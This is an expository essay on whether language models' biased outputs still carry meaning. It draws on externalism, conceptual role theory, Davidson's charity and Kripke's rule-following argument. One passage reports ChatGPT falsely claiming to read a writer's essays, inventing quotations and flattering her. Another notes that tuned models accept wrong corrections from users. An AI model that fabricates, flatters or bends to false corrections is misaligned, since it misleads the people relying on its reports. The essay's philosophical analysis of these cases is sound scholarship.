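Suppose a tester writes twenty unrelated passages about male nurses, worded so that the usual associations favour "she". Suppose also, using invented numbers, that a system driven only by word statistics has a 0.30 probability of getting each pronoun wrong, while a system that is sensitive to meaning but imperfect has a 0.03 probability. Each error then multiplies the odds in favour of the Statistical Hypothesis by 10, and each correct pronoun multiplies them by 0.70/0.97, or about 0.72.

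If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, six errors in twenty passages make the Statistical Hypothesis about 10,000 times as likely as the other hypothesis. With only one error in twenty, the other hypothesis is about 49 times as likely, because the nineteen correct pronouns outweigh the mistake. A few striking errors are therefore very weak evidence unless the number of attempts is also reported.

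The result also depends on how often a system that understands would make the same error, and the best guide to that is the human error rate. If careful human writers also got 30 per cent of these pronouns wrong, the errors would not be evidence for either hypothesis.

People make errors that follow associations. Stone and Stojnić describe psychologists' explanation for slips of the tongue. When a speaker is about to say "dog", related words such as "cat" and "bone" also become active in memory, and the speaker sometimes says one of them instead. This is how someone who knows all about tennis can say "tennis bat". Such slips refute the claim that a system that grasps meaning never follows mere association.

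Titus has a reasonable reply to the comparison with people. We have much other evidence that people understand what they say, including the range of things they do, our own experience of understanding, and the similarity of human brains, so a single slip does little to change our view. We have less evidence about a language model, and we can't assume that it works as we do inside. In terms of the formula, she starts with higher odds for the Statistical Hypothesis in a model than in a person. But those higher starting odds don't make the same error stronger evidence against the model.

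### What would refute her

Titus says she would change her mind if, for example, a model behaved in a way that word statistics could not plausibly explain. Such behaviour is hard to find because "word statistics" can cover almost anything. In the text "Every nurse on the ward was a woman except the one who answered me. I thanked", the next word should be "him", although nearly everything in the passage is associated with women. If a model gets this right, a defender of the Statistical Hypothesis could say that it had learned a more complicated statistical pattern about exceptions. If every such pattern counts as statistics, no success in predicting text could refute the hypothesis.

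The hypothesis is testable only if it specifies simpler statistics, such as how common words are and which ones occur together. One piece of evidence against that version is that neural networks separated impossible events from inconceivable ones in the tests by Hu, Sosa and Ullman, while a program without a neural network did not. Other evidence supports it, such as the preference for "medication" over "guest" that Michaelov and colleagues found in the sentence about a cure.

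The other way to refute Titus is a causal analysis, which uses interventions on the network to test a simple model of how it might work, with variables that stand for meanings. She accepts this approach but adds two demands:

- **A comparison with the rival.** The model built on meanings has to explain the network better than one built on which words occur together.
- **No special training.** The sensitivity to meaning has to come from general training. In 2021, Atticus Geiger and others found promising results for a version of BERT, but they had trained it further on labelled examples of the very structure they were looking for.

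In the passage about the ward, a variable for the gender of the person who answered would be set to "man", while a variable for which words occur with "nurse" would still favour "woman". Researchers could look for both variables and test which one controls the next word. Abassy and colleagues came fairly close to what Titus asks for when they intervened on how characteristic a property is. But they compared this intervention only with random changes, not with a change to information about which words occur together, so her first demand remains unmet.

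Titus also considers whether human feedback could make a model sensitive to meaning, which would fit Millière and Buckner's point about post-training. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was about twice as truthful as GPT-3 on one test, but nearly all the gain came from answers such as "I have no comment". She concludes that the feedback mostly blocked bad answers. That seems a fair reading of a model from 2022, but the result is weak evidence about later models, which have had far more post-training.

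Another reply is that sensitivity to how people use words is the same thing as sensitivity to meaning, much as the slogan "bias is meaning" suggested. Titus answers that people who judge whether Linda is a typical feminist are thinking about Linda and about feminists. If meaning were only a pattern among words, we would be wrong about our own understanding, which seems to be about things as well as words. Defenders of the reply would have to accept that we are wrong about this or explain how a pattern among words can be about Linda.

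### Calling an output false assumes that it means something

Stone and Stojnić use people's criticisms of chatbots' output to argue against the idea that it is meaningless. They discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT had not retrieved her essays, but its replies called one "a stunning piece", stated that it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written.

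One can object that the chatbot's statement about reading was false, its quotations fabricated and its praise flattery. Like the complaint about "she" for Tom, each objection depends on what the words mean. "I am actually reading them" is false only if it means that the speaker is reading them, and "stunning" flatters a writer only because it is a term of praise. Someone who argues that a chatbot's sentence is meaningless because it is false contradicts themselves.

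This applies to fewer biases than it might seem to. A tester can count how often a model chooses option A, or how often the string "she" follows "nurse", without assuming that either means anything. Calling the second pattern a stereotype about women does assume that the words mean something.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye can also avoid the contradiction, because they never argue from falsehood. When they criticise an output, they can say that it would be false if a person had written it. Stone and Stojnić rightly find such paraphrases cumbersome, but that does not refute the position. Their more serious objection is that people's words also keep their meaning when the speaker did not intend to say them. If someone in a quiz means to say "cats" but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae", the answer is false and earns no points.

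That example is a problem for the premise that literal meaning requires the right intention. It also suggests another way to explain Sita's remark about the bat. According to Stone and Stojnić, the meaning depends on which word the speaker's mental processes selected, and Sita's selected the word for the animal. Her sentence is then false for the reason most people would give, but no intention has to fix its meaning. If this is right, a chatbot's sentence can have its ordinary meaning as long as the network selects words in a suitable way and those words have the right history.

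### The sentence and the system

Stone and Stojnić set aside the question of whether Claude itself means anything when it produces "Madrid is the capital of Spain", and they call meaning "a low bar". To show how low, they imagine Guinzburg's conversation coming from hidden human workers, from a simple program that stitches together passages from other texts, or from a neural network. In their view, the sentences would have the same meaning in all three cases. Since the stitching program is mindless, a meaningful sentence is not by itself evidence that its source understands anything.

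They list Titus among those who doubt that chatbots' output is meaningful, but their reply does not refute her argument. The Functioning Criterion is about what drives the system, and a sentence can be false in English even if only word statistics produced it. So a critic can consistently say that the chatbot's sentence about Tom is false and that the chatbot has no idea what a nurse is. To support the second claim, though, the critic needs evidence about how the chatbot came to produce "she".

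## Theories on which words keep their meaning when the speaker errs

The sentence "All nurses are women" is false, but only because "nurse" still means nurse when someone says it. Any theory of meaning has to allow for such mistakes. The main theories differ in how much error they allow and of what kind, so they lead to different verdicts on the same biased output.

### Being wrong about the person you name

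In his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name still refers to the same person when the speaker is badly mistaken about that person. He was opposing an older view, which he attributed to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, that a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker associates with it. On that view, a bad enough mistake would change who the name refers to.

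In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) adapt Kripke's argument from error. Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads in one sentence that Peano proved arithmetic to be incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this, so Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is false, and the description he associates with the name fits Gödel. If that description settled the reference, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and his text message "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" would be true. But the message is a false claim about Peano.

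The argument from ignorance concerns speakers who know too little to single anyone out. In Kripke's example, a person who knows that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist, but would have trouble telling him apart from Murray Gell-Mann, can still talk about Feynman.

Kripke proposed instead that someone gives a thing its name in a kind of baptism, and speakers then pass the name along a chain. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, whatever Luke believes, because the chain leads back through the writer of the sentence to Peano. Putnam added a division of linguistic labour, in which ordinary speakers use "beech" for whatever trees the experts count as beeches. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but one of them who points at an elm and says "This is a beech" is still wrong. Both ideas are versions of externalism, the view that reference depends partly on things outside the speaker's head.

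Mandelkern and Linzen use externalism to answer the argument that a model learns only from form. The words in the training text have histories that connect them to things, and a model, like Luke, does not need access to those histories. If a model trained on Luke's sentence repeats the falsehood, its output may be about Peano too. That depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name, which they leave open.

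To show that a speaker isolated from the world can still refer to things in it, they imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has learned to exchange messages through a text screen. They expect most people to accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. That seems right, but Izzy also has a human mind and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Someone who thinks reference requires a mind can agree that Izzy's words refer and still deny that a model's do.

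Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that externalism covers not only names but also words for social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard". He draws on Sally Haslanger, who holds that a word can pick out an objective type through examples even if nobody can state the conditions for belonging to it. "Nurse" looks like a good candidate because licensing boards determine who counts as a nurse, roughly as botanists determine which trees count as beeches.

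Suppose a model wrote "she" for every nurse and stated that no man could be a nurse. Under externalism, its word "nurse" would still apply to male nurses, so the claim would be false. No degree of bias would change what the word refers to.

### Mistakes that change a word's reference

Some mistakes change what a word refers to, as Gareth Evans showed with "Madagascar". The name once referred to part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and applied it to the island without intending to rename anything. Evans proposed that a name refers to the main causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. Once that information came mostly from the island, the name referred to the island.

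Koch adapts this proposal to models, which he assumes have no beliefs. On his account, the information a model associates with a name is roughly the statistics of the words around it, which come from people's writing. The name refers to whatever was the main source of those people's information. So a bias that appears only in one model's output doesn't change what the name refers to, but a confusion found throughout a community's writing might.

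A biased model could still help change a word's meaning by influencing the people who read its output. If readers of chatbot stories came to reserve "nurse" for women, the word's meaning would change, as it has before, but only because people had begun using it differently.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, also starts from Evans and concludes that models can use names meaningfully but cannot be producers in a naming practice. Producers know the bearer of a name and keep the practice attached to that person, while everyone else relies on them. This helps to explain why a model can make many mistakes about Peano without changing what "Peano" refers to, since nobody relies on the model to keep track of him.

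### Whether borrowing a word takes an intention

For Kripke, a name keeps its reference along the chain only if each speaker who picks it up intends to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, my use of it does not refer to the emperor.

Luke can be wrong about nearly everything and still refer to Peano, but only if he intends to defer to other people's use of the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this condition to argue against Mandelkern and Linzen, and Gary Ostertag has raised the same challenge. The challenge would also apply to a model that never made a mistake, so it does not depend on bias.

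Mandelkern and Linzen reply by distinguishing a thick intention from a thin one. A speaker with the thick intention means to refer to whatever fits their own beliefs, and Luke's case shows that reference does not work that way. The thin intention is an implicit readiness to use words as the community does. Small children seem to have it before they can say anything coherent about reference. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim that models have it, but they warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

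Koch argues that a model can do without any intention to use a name as others have used it. Kripke's condition is meant to ensure continuity between earlier and later uses of a name, and people need the intention because they are free to give a name they have heard to something else, such as a pet aardvark. Developers build a model to go on using words as they are used in its training text, so the design provides the continuity. Koch adds that even people need the intention only when they first pick up a name. Afterwards, it is enough that they don't intend to use it differently.

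Mitchell Green objected, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), that this strategy is needlessly controversial. One of his complaints is that models do not use words in "just the same way" as people do. Koch answers, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, that he means only that a model continues the practice of using a name for a certain thing. By this standard, a model can write "she" for nurses more often than its training text does, as some do, without breaking the chain, just as a novelist who writes only about female nurses still calls nurses "nurses". Using "nurse" for plumbers might break it.

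Green's own proposal relies on J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which means producing words in a way that respects their grammar. A person can perform one by repeating a Swahili sentence without knowing what it means, and the words keep their Swahili meaning. Green thinks models do the same. Koch replies that phatic acts need intentions too, because a cough that sounds exactly like "go" is not an utterance of the word "go", even if the person coughing speaks perfect English.

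According to Millière and Buckner, Jessica Pepp goes further than Koch by dropping the requirement altogether in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025). She cites children's use of language and cases where people refer to something involuntarily, and concludes that mechanical repetition can be enough for reference. Emma Borg also thinks the inherited links are enough to give a model's sentences their standard content, but she denies that models have the "original intentionality" needed for agency or conscious understanding.

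These accounts make it easy to refer to something. If mechanical repetition is enough, a parrot that has learned to say "Peano" may refer to Peano too. I don't think this refutes Pepp, but it means that a model's success in referring would be very weak evidence of understanding.

### Copied words and invented names

A photocopied page about Shakespeare is about Shakespeare even though the photocopier has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this derivative meaning, because the copy gets its meaning from something a person wrote. They ask whether a model's output could be meaningful in the same way even when the sentence is new.

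On one theory, if a program picks single words at random from human texts, each word keeps its meaning but the string as a whole has none, even if it happens to read "Shakespeare was born in 1564". If a different program takes that sentence and swaps in another name, its output, "Barack Obama was born in 1564", is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

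Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models transmit a general feature of their training text, its intelligibility. Models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, while models trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. New sentences from a model trained on intelligible text can therefore be derivatively meaningful.

On this account, a model's words keep their meaning when it gives a false answer about Shakespeare's birth. If it reliably answered such questions with gibberish, that would be some evidence that it lacked the required sensitivity. Its words also keep their meaning when it produces a stereotype, because a stereotype is intelligible.

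The account has difficulty explaining names that a model makes up. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts under it. Its output described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed when the Terror ended. The name seems to refer to Maximilien Robespierre, but it is very unlikely that anyone in the training text had called him that, so the model probably had no earlier reference to copy.

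Perhaps the reference comes from someone else's intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, which rejects Koch's chains, attributes it to the intentions behind a model's design. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that designers can supply the reference in general. If one team built a model to measure the probability of sentences and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot's text had meaning. The user's intentions are not essential either, since a program generating random prompts could produce the same request by chance. They think the reader's intentions are more promising, but a reader can understand words that the wind writes in sand just as well, and it is then hard to explain why those words mean nothing.

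Errors threaten the reference of an invented name more than that of an inherited one, because an invented name has no history of use to fix whom it refers to. One of GPT-4's clues was that Starlight wrote a famous pamphlet defending the third estate, the commoners of France. That fits Emmanuel Sieyès at least as well as Robespierre, and Sieyès survived the Revolution. One doubtful clue does little harm while the others point to Robespierre. But if half the clues fitted one man and half the other, nothing in the text would settle whom the name referred to. We would have to find something inside the model that connected the name to one of them.

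### Meaning as a place in a network

Many meaningful expressions have no referent. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, mention "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion". They also discuss "postage stamp", which has referents, but its meaning does not seem to depend on them. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or make them too small to see. Something is a stamp, very roughly, if you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered.

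In conceptual role theories, a word's meaning lies in its links to other concepts, which together make up its conceptual role. "Postage stamp", for example, is linked to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them, although nobody had redefined "stamp". Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of the role, important for some words and absent for others.

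They think a model can learn conceptual roles from text because people's conceptual roles produced the text, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Their other example is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It was never shown a zinc ion, yet it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

Bias is a problem for the theory that a word's meaning consists of the links a speaker makes between it and other expressions. Suppose a model links "nurse" to "works in healthcare" and "looks after patients", and just as firmly to "is a woman". On this theory, the model's word "nurse" means something like "female nurse". "All nurses are women" is then true as the model uses the words, and its output "Tom cannot be a nurse" doesn't contradict our claim that he can. The theory therefore treats an apparent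 prejudice as a difference in how the model uses a word.

This is hard to accept, since Tom would lose the job either way. Externalists avoid this conclusion because, for them, "nurse" applies to Tom whatever the model infers. They also argue directly against identifying meaning with inference. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have made the same inferences with the word "water", but they would have been talking about different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill can answer that reference is part of the role of a word like "water". If it is also part of the role of "nurse", though, they need to explain how a model's word gets its reference.

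The theory also faces the problem of holism. If every link contributes to meaning and every word is linked to others, changing one link may change the meaning of every word. Developers who trained a model to accept that nurses can be men would then have changed the meaning of all its words. They could not say that the model had learned something new about nurses, because "nurse" would no longer mean what it meant before the training.

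One solution is to count only some links as part of a word's meaning, but this requires a boundary between meaning and fact, which Quine said nobody had drawn. Another is to require only that meanings be similar, not identical. Suppose we rate the strength of 100 links from "nurse" on a scale from 0 to 1. A model matches a typical speaker on all of them except "is a woman", which is 0.87 for the speaker and 1.00 for the model. The average difference is 0.0013, so the speaker and the model mean almost the same thing by "nurse", and we can again say that the model is wrong about nurses.

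But that average gives every link equal weight. If "is a woman" counted for half the total, the difference would be 0.065, or fifty times as large. To choose the weights, we have to decide how much each link matters to the meaning, which is the same problem Quine raised.

A word's conceptual role also includes the conditions under which speakers drop an inference they usually draw from it. A speaker may assume that an unnamed nurse is a woman, then drop the assumption on hearing that the nurse is named Tom. If a model does the same, its assumption is an ordinary default, and an occasional "she" for Tom is a mistake in applying it. If the model kept the assumption however the story was worded, a defender of conceptual role theory would have better grounds for saying that the model's word "nurse" had a different meaning. Stories about unnamed nurses cannot distinguish these two cases.

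Millière and Buckner mention a more basic doubt. Ned Block, who developed this kind of theory, required a concept's role to connect perception with action, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. It's also unclear whether the correlations a model learns are inferences, which can be correct or incorrect, or only resemble them.

### Five positions on what models have

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

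Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate according to whether writers credit models with inferential semantics, referential semantics or both, a distinction he takes from Marconi. He finds five standard positions:

| What models have | What connects their words to the world | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | Nothing | Bender and Koller |
| Inferential semantics | Nothing | Piantadosi and Hill |
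| Inferential and referential semantics | A match between the layout of a model's internal states and the layout of the world | Søgaard in earlier work |
| Inferential and referential semantics | The chains of communication behind the training text | Mandelkern and Linzen, Lederman and Mahowald, Koch |
| Inferential semantics, plus referential semantics in chatbots | Human feedback | Mollo and Millière |

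Some of these classifications are approximate. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference plays a part in meaning, and Lederman and Mahowald are open to the idea that models lack semantic understanding. Søgaard now combines the internal match with the external chains, arguing that colour words may depend more on the match and proper names more on the chains.

One of Søgaard's arguments against relying on chains alone concerns an error that does not show in the output. Two models with the same training text both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because people slam doors and the other because it has wrongly associated Benny with doors. Their words have the same history, so externalism gives no reason to say that one model understands the sentence better. Søgaard is right about that, but Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that a model's words can refer. The confused model's "door" can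 refer to doors even if its grasp of "slam" is poor.

Søgaard also rejects the idea that only chatbots refer. If a model were already so good that training on human feedback changed nothing, the versions before and after training would be identical, yet only the later one would refer to anything. He calls this absurd. Externalists may be less troubled, since they take Twin Earth to show that two speakers can be alike on the inside and still refer to different things.

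If reference depends on a match between the layout of words in a model and the layout of things in the world, the extent of an error matters. Researchers have aligned the embeddings of different languages without a dictionary because words form similar patterns in each. A model that places "nurse" a little too close to "woman" could still match the world well overall, but there might be no good match if hundreds of words were out of place.

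### How much a speaker has to get right

The philosopher Donald Davidson reached a similar conclusion by asking how anyone could interpret a completely unfamiliar language. An interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts and in what circumstances. But the speaker accepts a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that the speaker is right about most things and to assign meanings accordingly.

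In one of his examples, a ketch, which is a two-masted sailing boat, goes by, and your companion admires the "handsome yawl". A yawl is a similar boat with its rear mast further back. Your companion may have misjudged the mast's position, but if they had a clear view and good eyesight, they more likely use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can decide only by considering what else they say about boats.

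Davidson concluded that error makes sense only against a background of mostly true belief. Someone who thinks that all nurses are women but agrees with us about hospitals, patients and training has a false belief about nurses. If they instead say that nurses carry ladders, mend roofs and never meet patients, it would be better to interpret "nurse" in their speech as meaning roofer.

For this reason, the spread of a bias matters more than its strength. Suppose an interpreter checks two models on 200 sentences about nurses:

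| Model | False sentences it accepts | Probability it gives each of them |
|---|---|---|
| One strong stereotype | 1 | 1.00 |
| Many weak errors | 90 | 0.55 |

The model with the stereotype is extremely biased about gender, but it is easy to interpret, and its mistakes are about nurses. The other model has only a weak tendency toward each of its mistakes, but it has so many that it is doubtful whether its word "nurse" refers to nurses. Most bias tests would flag the first model because they measure the strength of a particular association.

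A preference for option A can affect answers on any subject. In the invented fifty-question test, the model chose the same content in both orders 38 times, which gives an interpreter plenty of evidence about what it believes. If it had chosen A in both orders every time, an interpreter could learn nothing about its beliefs from the answers and would have to try another format.

Lederman and Mahowald apply a related view, interpretationism, to invented names. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. A falling apple fails this test, because we can predict its behaviour better from gravity than from a desire to reach the ground. GPT-4 might pass in the Starlight case, because we can predict how it will answer further questions about Starlight if we suppose that it intends the name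 to refer to Robespierre.

The same standard can also count against a model. When GPT-4 answered 30 for a string of 29 letters, its bias toward common numbers predicted the answer better than any belief about the string would. An interpretationist could therefore credit GPT-4 with beliefs about the French Revolution but none about the length of that string.

Davidson himself would probably have wanted more evidence than a language model's text. In a 1990 essay on Turing's test, he argued that typed answers are not enough to show that a machine means anything, because an interpreter also has to see how its words connect with things in the world.

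Luke looks like a counterexample to charity, since his one substantive belief about Peano is false. Davidson could reply that Luke has many true background beliefs, such as that Peano was a person and that arithmetic is about numbers. The two theories differ on whether those general beliefs help fix the reference or are merely beliefs that most speakers happen to have.

### Being disposed to make mistakes

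In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke used an argument he found in Wittgenstein to attack the seemingly simpler view that a word means whatever the speaker is disposed to apply it to. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Your past answers fit addition, but they fit "quaddition" equally well, a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke asks what makes it true that you meant addition. The natural answer is that you would have said 125 if asked for 68 + 57.

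Kripke objects that people also have dispositions to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will answer 115 when asked for 68 + 57. If dispositions determine meaning, this person doesn't mean addition by "plus", but some other function for which 115 is the right answer. By the same reasoning, nothing a speaker regularly gets wrong would count as a mistake.

A language model is a very clear case of the problem, because its next-word probabilities make its dispositions explicit. If GPT-4 regularly outputs "30" for strings of both 29 and 30 letters, a theory based on dispositions implies that its "30" means "29 or 30", and that it counted correctly in both cases. The frog and bee examples pose the same difficulty for simple causal theories.

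A defender might say that the meaning is fixed by the answer a speaker gives most often. This works for random errors but not for regular ones, which look exactly like a rule. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time and its answers are independent, the majority of 21 answers will be right about 97 per cent of the time. If a bias instead makes it give the same wrong answer 70 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong about 97 per cent of the time, and more attempts will make a wrong majority even more likely.

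Another defence is to count only what speakers would say under good conditions, when they have time and are not distracted. For a model, this might mean letting it reason first. But with reasoning, o1 still did worse on ciphers with improbable answers. We could keep adjusting the conditions until the answers came out right, but we would already have to know which answers were right, and so what the model meant. Theories that appeal to the function of an internal state avoid this problem, because they take the standard of correctness from the state's history.

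On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, nothing about a person considered in isolation makes it true that they mean addition by "plus". The rest of us say that they mean addition if their answers agree with ours often enough and they generally accept correction. On this account, GPT-4's answer of 30 is wrong because people who count the letters get 29.

Whether a chatbot accepts correction is an awkward test, because tuned models often change their answers when a user suggests a wrong one. A model that accepts a correction may be doing so only because the user suggested it. A tester would have to offer false corrections as well as true ones and see whether the model can tell them apart.

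The community can only correct errors it notices. If nearly everyone assumed that an unnamed nurse was a woman, few people would object when a model did the same. People would still object if the model called Tom "she", because the text says he is a man.

### Verdicts on three kinds of bias

The verdicts below assume that each bias is regular and that the model otherwise uses language normally.

| Theory | "She" for a nurse called Tom | "30" for a string of 29 letters | Option A, whatever it says |
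|---|---|---|---|
| Externalism | Meaning survives, because the history of "nurse" and "she" fixes what they apply to | Meaning survives, because "30" inherits its reference from people's use | Meaning survives, because the words in the options refer to the same things whichever one the model picks |
| Conceptual role | Meaning survives if the link from "nurse" to "woman" usually gives way to contrary facts, and may change if it never does | Meaning largely survives if the model still places 30 after 29 and uses it correctly in sums | Meaning survives if the model draws the right inferences in other formats |
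| Charity | Meaning survives, because one false belief about nurses leaves many true ones | Meaning survives if the model is right about most other numbers | Uncertain if the preference decides most answers, because they then reveal no beliefs |
| Dispositions alone | Meaning changes, because "she" would correctly apply to male nurses | Meaning changes, because "30" would mean "29 or 30" | Meaning changes, because "the correct option" would mean "option A" |
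| Agreement with a community | Meaning survives if the model usually agrees with other speakers, who would call this "she" a mistake | Meaning survives if the model usually counts as others do, because their count shows the error | Uncertain if the preference decides most answers, because the model then agrees with others only by luck |
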